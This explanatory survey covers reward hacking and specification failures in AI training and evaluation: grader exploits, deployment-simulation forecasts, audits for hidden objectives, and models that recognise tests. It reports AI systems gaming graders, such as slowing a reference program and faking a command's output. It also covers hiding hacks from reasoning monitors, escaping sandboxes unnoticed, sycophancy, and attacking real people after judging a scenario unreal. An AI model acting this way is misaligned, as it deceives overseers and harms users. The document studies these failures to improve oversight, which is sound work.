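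In the simplest version, the attacker could not read the grader's code, and agents working on different tasks did not share their patches. The search ended after two rounds. The rate at which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fooled the grader fell from 76 percent of attempts to 20 percent, but the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 61 percent. When the attacker could read the grader's code and agents shared their patches, both rates fell to zero. A search that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that an objective is sound, unless the searcher could examine the objective closely.

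One exploit shows why reading the grader helps. KernelBench calculates the speedup as

speedup = running time of the reference program / running time of the submitted program

A submission can raise the speedup ratio by running faster or by slowing down the reference program. An attacker with access to the code noticed this and slowed the reference program, producing a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of the 49 attempts without access did this. A human reviewer could also have found the flaw from the formula, without running any code, by asking what could change each part of the fraction.

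Patching a grader can also make it reject honest solutions. The final patched KernelBench grader at first rejected every one, because the agents had tested their patches only against a reference program that did not use a common method of submitting code. After Zhong and colleagues loosened two of the patches, the grader accepted at least 92 percent of honest attempts and still blocked the attacks.

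The results were weaker on Terminal Bench, whose tasks are more varied. Gemini's success rate fell from 39 to 17 percent when it devised its own attacks, but only from 50 to 39 percent when it followed ideas from human researchers. Zhong and colleagues think some of the human ideas took creative leaps that current agents don't make. This is a reason to use both human and AI reviewers.

A few objectives can't be repaired in their current form. One task asks a model to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no grader there can check whether the model overwrote the file. A reviewer could predict that failure just by asking what the grader can observe.

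### Hackable tasks and tasks that models hack

Zhong and colleagues also measured how common exploitable graders are. They gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five collections and told them to pass without doing the work. The models saw only the task descriptions, yet they found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16 percent. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the grader checked it with a command that lists the available resolutions. The models replaced that command with a script that printed the three expected lines.

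The 16 percent is the share of tasks that these models could hack when told to. More tasks may have flaws, and a model in training may never exploit some of the 323. The theorem on hackable proxies implies that almost any imperfect measure can be gamed in principle, so it is more useful to know how often models do it.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides evidence on both reward audits before training and what training finds. The audit began with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests and the developers' own fixes. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported that 14 of the tasks (28.6 percent) were hackable. In the November revision, Rajan compared each exploit with the developers' fix and lowered the count to 11 (22.4 percent), because on three tasks the "exploit" was the correct repair.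 The remaining 11 may also include valid alternative fixes, because only four tasks had an exploit that behaved differently from the developers' fix on a case that the bug report described.

Rajan also looked at solutions that tests had already rewarded. In one public training set, 873 accepted solutions differed from the reference fix, and an AI reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9 percent) to be wrong. One of the 60 treated the exact input used in the test as a special case. A second AI reviewer agreed on 56 of the 60 verdicts, but no person reviewed them.

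DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, allows a rough estimate of a catch rate. Rajan had a model attack 112 of its tasks and found 9 that the model could hack. Rajan then checked 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models on the 103 tasks not already fixed or excluded, and found 12 wrong solutions across 8 tasks. Those 103 tasks appear to leave out the 9 that the attack had flagged. If so, ordinary use revealed 8 flawed tasks that the attack had missed, and the attack caught 9 of at least 17, or about half. This is a little below the hospital teams' catch rates. The attacking model had only two attempts at each task, and might have found more flaws with more attempts.

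Tasks can also remain hackable after experts have worked on them. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 of the tasks in the new version and could still hack 23.

A method that needed fewer resources found flaws in five graders that none of Rajan's attacks had exposed. Rajan took correct answers to 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as rescaling the numbers or replacing them with blanks, and submitted them to the graders. The five graders accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations the task required were missing. The attacks were attempts to avoid doing the work, whereas corrupting a correct answer tests whether the grader detects mistakes.

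### Whether foresight weakens as models improve

An audit, like a reward function, may be adequate for one model but not for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how capability affects reward hacking in much simpler agents. They trained agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. In four of the five cases that ended in reward hacking, behaviour changed abruptly once the agents passed a certain size.

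In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Small agents let their cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp. Suppose, for example, that one car is waiting to join 19 others. If it merges and all 20 slow to 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If it stops and the others continue at 30, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5. Stopping the car earns a higher reward, even though that car never completes its journey.

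A reviewer could have done this calculation before training. However, the reward would have appeared to work in a trial run with a small agent. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually rose together would not have been reliable either. They did in most of the settings Pan and colleagues examined, including some where the agents hacked the reward, but they did not in this merging example.

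Pan and colleagues set out to study faulty rewards, but they also found a flaw they had not planned. In the video game, they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could harm it.

Language models show a less regular pattern. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made them game their tasks more often, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found only a weak effect when they let a model reason for longer. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where extra reasoning reduced gaming. Among the leading models, xAI's Grok 4 gamed most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least often. The rate of gaming probably depends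 on developers' training choices as well as on a model's capability, so a designer can't predict it from capability alone.

A model's ability still limits what it can exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that before reasoning training, some models were too weak to make progress on the more complicated tasks and so could not game them. An audit that used such a model would have missed the exploits in those tasks.

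Better models also make better auditors. When Rajan replaced the original attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number of SWE-bench tasks found to be hackable rose from 11 of 49 to 28 or 29, depending on the run, with no change to the tests. Part of the increase may be artificial, because Rajan showed both attackers some of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without that help, the newer model could hack about 16 of the 49.

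How much a team can foresee therefore depends partly on the capability gap between the model that searches for exploits and the model being trained. Access to the grader can make up for some of that gap. Zhong and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, to patch graders that Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked. The patches stopped the attacks on KernelBench but not on Terminal Bench. They also argue that models of the same generation tend to find the same exploits, so a developer should update the searching model along with the model being trained. A model may still learn new exploits during training, so Xiaomi's team kept auditing rollouts after its hack agent had stopped finding anything. Rajan recommends that anyone who publishes a hackability rate name the attacker and repeat the attack several times.

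## How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

Even when testers can observe a trained model, they have to predict what it will do with millions of users, and how often. Most safety tests are poorly suited to this because testers usually write the prompts themselves or pick ones that earlier models handled badly. The failure rate on a test can therefore be far from the rate in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for forecasting failure rates in use and compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release.

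### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
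4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The result is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the new model misstated what its tools had done in 20 of 100,000 regenerated replies, the forecast would be 20 per 100,000. Testers don't have to imagine the situations in which the model might fail, because past users have supplied them. The method needs an earlier model that people have already used, which gives some support to OpenAI's argument for learning from each release.

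The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with business customers, with programmers using the models directly, and with users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, as well as any conversations with attached files.

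An AI grader labelled both the regenerated replies and the real ones, so comparing them can't reveal mistakes the grader makes in both. If the grader missed half of all lies, a forecast could match the measured rate perfectly while both rates were half the true one.

### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The first two sets were retrospective, because people had already been using those models for months. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the data from real use against which it would check them.

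OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast across all three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

The team also checked whether the method could predict if each misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use difficult prompts from real conversations and cover nine of the categories. The table shows the cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The split between releases is calculated from the published results.

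| Release | Simulation right | Older tests right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (retrospective) | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (blinded) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All three | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The simulation did better than the older tests in five cases and worse in none. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer in the older tests, so those tests could not show a change. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

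Someone deciding whether to release a model can see which simulated rates have changed, but not which real rates will change a lot. The published figures for these nine categories include 12 cases where the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them. That is still a good record, although only four of the 12 cases come from the blinded forecasts.

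### Assuming that nothing changes

An easier way to forecast a new model's behaviour is to assume that it will misbehave as often as the last one. Before they saw the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their method would predict more accurately than this assumption. The results did not support the hypothesis.

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

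| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

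The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation forecast this very accurately. But the forecasts for invented facts and for the calculator were much less accurate than repeating the old rate. Across all 20 categories, the median error works out at about 1.5 both for the GPT-5.4 forecasts and for assuming no change.

The registered test used a score that measures how surprising the real count is, given the forecast:

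score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of cases found in N replies. Lower scores are better, and common behaviours influence the score most because K is larger for them. On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than a forecast of no change (p-value = 0.66). Its poor forecast for invented facts worsened its score about as much as its good forecast for lying about tools improved it, and the calculator error accounts for most of the remaining difference.

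The simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This makes sense, because the old rate is already a good forecast when little changes. A developer could reasonably investigate a large change in simulation while remaining wary of the exact number.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The new forecasts were blind to those results but came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either the old rates or the older tests.

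The April forecasts at first beat the older tests convincingly (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues then found an error in how they had calculated the older tests' estimates. Correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the data. They also corrected a copying error that had made the old rate for invented facts look like a worse forecast than it was. Both corrections weakened the case for their own method, which makes the remaining results easier to trust.

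At least one forecast was public at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534 percent of replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The study later measured 63.4. If the two figures are comparable, the published forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4, but it was closer than the revised forecast of 36.5.

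### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a specification failure that OpenAI already knew about. GPT-5.1 had a habit of opening its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI researchers named this calculator hacking and, in December 2025, traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Calls to the tool were a proxy for the intended goal, which was presumably to look things up when that would help the user, so the model could earn the reward by typing a sum into the browser without serving that goal.

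A review before training might not have caught this. A reviewer who examined how the code calculated the reward could have looked for the simplest tool call that would earn credit. But the credit came from a bug, so a reviewer working from a description of the intended reward might have found nothing wrong.

In the simulation, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer conversations from the GPT-5 period and ran their automated audit on the replies. They concluded that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 also showed the behaviour at a similar rate when it answered conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024,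 so it could have been found without OpenAI's private data.

This is the study's clearest example of how a developer could have caught a specification failure between training and release. But Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about when it ran the audit.

Their later forecast shows that detecting a behaviour is easier than predicting its rate. Based on the simulation, they predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in real use of GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Instead, it roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have given a closer estimate, about a third of the actual rate.

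To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that real users had held with it. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from how the simulation ran the model. They compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations to measure the effect of changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation setup, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setup, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team had generated the replies with different software from what it uses to serve users, and says it has since fixed this.

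### Simulating agents

Realistic tests are harder to build when a model works as an agent, because a coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files elsewhere. The developer can't safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model make up the tools' responses.

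A test of the simulation's realism used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the model standing in for the tools could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

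When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real ones. This confirms that the setup was realistic, but forecasting a new model's behaviour is a harder test. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not report how that forecast compared with GPT-5.5's behaviour in later use.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never tried to get around an automatic safeguard, whereas Sol did in 5 percent of cases. These forecasts are encouraging but need the same check against real use as the earlier ones.

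### A search for a planted objective

Nobody knows how many problems an audit of a real model has missed. Researchers can test an audit by planting a problem in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, did this with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective.

Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models would rate highly.

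Four teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour in the model and explain its cause, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and all three found the model's objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The game shows that people can find a hidden objective without being told what it is. However, the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, which gave them a reason to keep looking, and the training data contained documents describing the biases. A real reward bug may leave no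 such documents. Only one team had restricted access, so we can't tell whether its result was due to that restriction or to the team's skill or luck.

Anthropic later tried to automate the search. In July 2025 it reported that an AI agent had solved the same game in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. The attempts were easy to repeat, but a single run that found nothing would have been little evidence that nothing was wrong.

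Access also matters outside such games, because external evaluators usually can't see a developer's training data or private conversations. In Sheahan and Carroll's results, public chats were a partial substitute for the private conversations. Forecasts from the public chats in WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average in the main study, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

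### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. This may not hold if the model can recognise the test, because it might then behave well for the grader and differently with ordinary users. According to OpenAI, test awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

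| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Features such as exam-style questions made the traditional tests easy to spot. Replayed conversations lack most of these features, and on all three measures the simulation was much closer to real use. This is probably the method's most important advantage over purpose-built tests. However, GPT-5.2 is now an old model, and a more capable one might detect differences that it missed, particularly in simulated tools.

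AI models have been recognising tests more often for some time. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on earlier OpenAI models, the speaker describes the rate of recognition rising from 2 to 20.6 percent between early and late stages of a single training run. By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

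A model can suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the model did not necessarily behave differently in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic's audit used tools that examine the model's internal activity to try to measure how often recognising a test influenced a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the audit found this influence in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct test results for the effect.

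A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

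Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it is treating the situation as unreal. The behaviour is still a warning because the model may reason the same way after release. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised as a test is only weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Reasoning that graders cannot see

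Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception. In OpenAI's study, a reply counted as stating invented facts only if the model's reasoning showed that it did not believe them. If future models stopped writing down that disbelief, the measured rate would fall both in simulation and in use. The forecast would look accurate even if the models were deceiving people as often as before.

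AISI's tests suggest that this is a practical concern. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. The report also described recent models as better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

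AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test measured whether the model could escape when told to, so it doesn't predict how often the model would try in ordinary use.

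### Rare failures and new kinds of use

Some failures are too rare for simulation to find. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then adjusting the estimated rate to compensate. That would help only if someone could identify those conversations. OpenAI therefore still recommends adversarial tests for rare and severe failures, and it continued to report results on its difficult prompts for the later GPT-5.6.

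A larger sample of old conversations wouldn't help predict how a model behaves in new kinds of use. People use a more capable model for tasks they would not have given its predecessor, and new tools create situations that no earlier conversation contains. This was less of a problem for the GPT-5.4 forecasts, because the model was a modest step from GPT-5.2 and people used the two in broadly similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden change in what models can do.

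The public chats in WildChat give some idea of how much this could matter. They are mostly short conversations from two or three years before the models that Sheahan and Carroll tested. In the six categories most closely related to agent work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. The age of the chats explains only part of this difference, because they also contain little agent work of any kind. A developer about to release a new sort of agent has the same lack of relevant examples.

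The method also regenerates only one reply at a time, so it may miss failures that develop only over a long session. Early experiments with longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts for chat. If an earlier model gave up, the recorded session ends there and doesn't show what a more persistent model, such as the OpenAI model that posted its results on GitHub, would have tried next.

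## What was known in advance in documented AI cases

Trials and audits measure how much people can foresee when asked to look for failures. Assessing foresight in a real case means finding out what somebody had written down before the failure happened. Doing this fairly requires dated evidence and the same grading rule for every case.

### A rule for grading the evidence

The grades below depend on the most specific thing anyone recorded before a product was released or, for an internal experiment, before training started.

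| Grade | What someone had recorded before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Direct warning | This objective will go wrong in this way |
| Known mechanism | The same mechanism has already caused the same kind of trouble elsewhere |
| General warning | Objectives of this broad type tend to go wrong |
| Nothing found | No warning of any kind, after a serious search |

An earlier case counts toward the second grade only if a reviewer could have learned from it what to test, because almost any two failures look alike when described loosely. The 1998 bicycle agent that rode in circles counts as a precedent for CoastRunners, since it gave reviewers a reason to check whether an agent can gain reward by returning to where it started. The general advice that game scores are imperfect doesn't count, because it wouldn't have led a reviewer to test the targets.

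The last grade will rarely apply to a recent failure. Researchers have warned for decades that agents exploit badly chosen rewards, so nearly every case had at least a general warning. The interesting distinction is between cases with only a general warning and cases where the mechanism was already known.

Recollections are weaker evidence than documents. A company's admission that it had no test for some behaviour is probably reliable, because it is embarrassing and staff could contradict it. But if the company adds that some employees had felt uneasy, it may be relying on memory, which can shift once people know the outcome.

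### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

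OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, a proxy for answer quality. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

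Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

2(1 − w) − 4w = 2 − 6w

Honesty earns more than flattery until w, the weight on thumbs ratings, passes one third. If w starts at zero, two changes that each add 0.2 would both pass when tested separately. Together they raise w to 0.4, and flattery then earns more than honesty.

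Before the release, OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in October 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A reviewer who knew this result and saw a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have known to measure sycophancy. The mechanism was therefore known, but this falls short of a direct warning because OpenAI mentions nobody who predicted that the new signal would have this effect.

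Expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closest to giving a direct warning. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI also had good results from its standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and from a small trial in which users liked the new model. It decided to launch despite the testers' concerns and later called that decision wrong.

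The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal also depended on that. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The testers' unease was vague, but it did not depend on whether users liked the answers.

It is harder to say whether overruling the testers was unreasonable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it does not report how often testers had felt that a harmless one was slightly off. It also published this account a week after the release, when hindsight could easily have made a mild complaint about tone sound like early detection of the problem.

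### Medical cost as a proxy for need

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complicated needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Such tools cover about 200 million people a year by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. It predicted a patient's medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

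The software did well on its written objective, which was to predict cost. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the predictions were about equally good for both groups. But the aim was to find the people who most needed care, and at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

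The gap arises because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this bias by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is a specification failure without reward hacking, since no system exploited a loophole.

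According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that health spending is lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same needs. They cite a book chapter from 1997, and their patient data come from 2013 to 2015. The finding directly concerned the assumption the software relied on, although it was not about software. It would have given a reviewer reason to compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. On that reading, the case is graded as a known mechanism.

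By a stricter standard, the 1997 chapter could count as only a general warning, because it described a gap in spending and not a failed algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues also cited the chapter to explain a bias they had already found, whereas a reviewer in 2013 would have had to pick out this gap from everything that makes medical spending differ from medical need, including barriers such as transport and child care, and providers' incentives.

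Still, the manufacturer evidently had the data to make this comparison itself, but lacked a reason to think of it. After Obermeyer and colleagues described their results, the company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

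One explanation is that the whole industry judged these tools by the same proxy. A 2016 review by the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Software that predicted cost well would pass that test even if cost was a poor measure of need. There was also a reasonable argument for using cost, since the programmes existed partly to save money and sicker patients cost more on average.

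Training models on different targets would have shown that the choice of target mattered. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict total costs and another to predict active chronic conditions, and compared the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs captured | Share of chronic conditions captured | Black share of the group |
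|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is somewhat better at its own task, but changing the target nearly doubles the Black share of the group. A designer who looked only at the first two columns would have seen an ordinary trade-off.

The doctors who used the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who eventually joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illness 26.9 percent. Years of professional use did not expose the flaw. Researchers found it by investigating the software with unusual access to its inputs, outputs and objective. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that developers should run "a basic set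 of audits" before a product reaches a patient.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a second model could catch an agent cheating on coding tasks by reading this reasoning. When the researchers penalised the agent during training for thoughts that revealed cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The absence of such thoughts had been a decent proxy for honest work, but it stopped being one once training rewarded it.

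Google later produced the same effect by accidentally applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. As it went on, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

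If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

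The mechanism was known if the run took place after March 2025. The passage that Cheng quotes doesn't date the run, though Google published the analysis 19 months after OpenAI's results. If the run came after those results, nobody at Google needed to predict anything new. The error was in the implementation, which gave the grader text that should have been withheld. As with calculator hacking, a reviewer who examined only the intended reward could have missed it.

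Other developers have made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8 percent of episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes similar errors in the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered them by building an automatic detection system and running it over past training.

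It is less clear that these exposures did harm. Redwood argues that Anthropic's error makes the model's reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of what the model intends, and that a careful company should not repeat it. The repetition is still relevant to foreseeability, because by the time of the later incident Anthropic had its own earlier one to learn from as well as the published research.

### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

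Some failures have no such precedent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and OpenAI trained the model for the "Nerdy" option with a reward intended to encourage playful language. OpenAI audited that reward and found that in 76.2 percent of the datasets, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

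The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model was not using the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only when it was. OpenAI thinks that answers mentioning creatures were included in later training data, which made the model even more likely to produce them.

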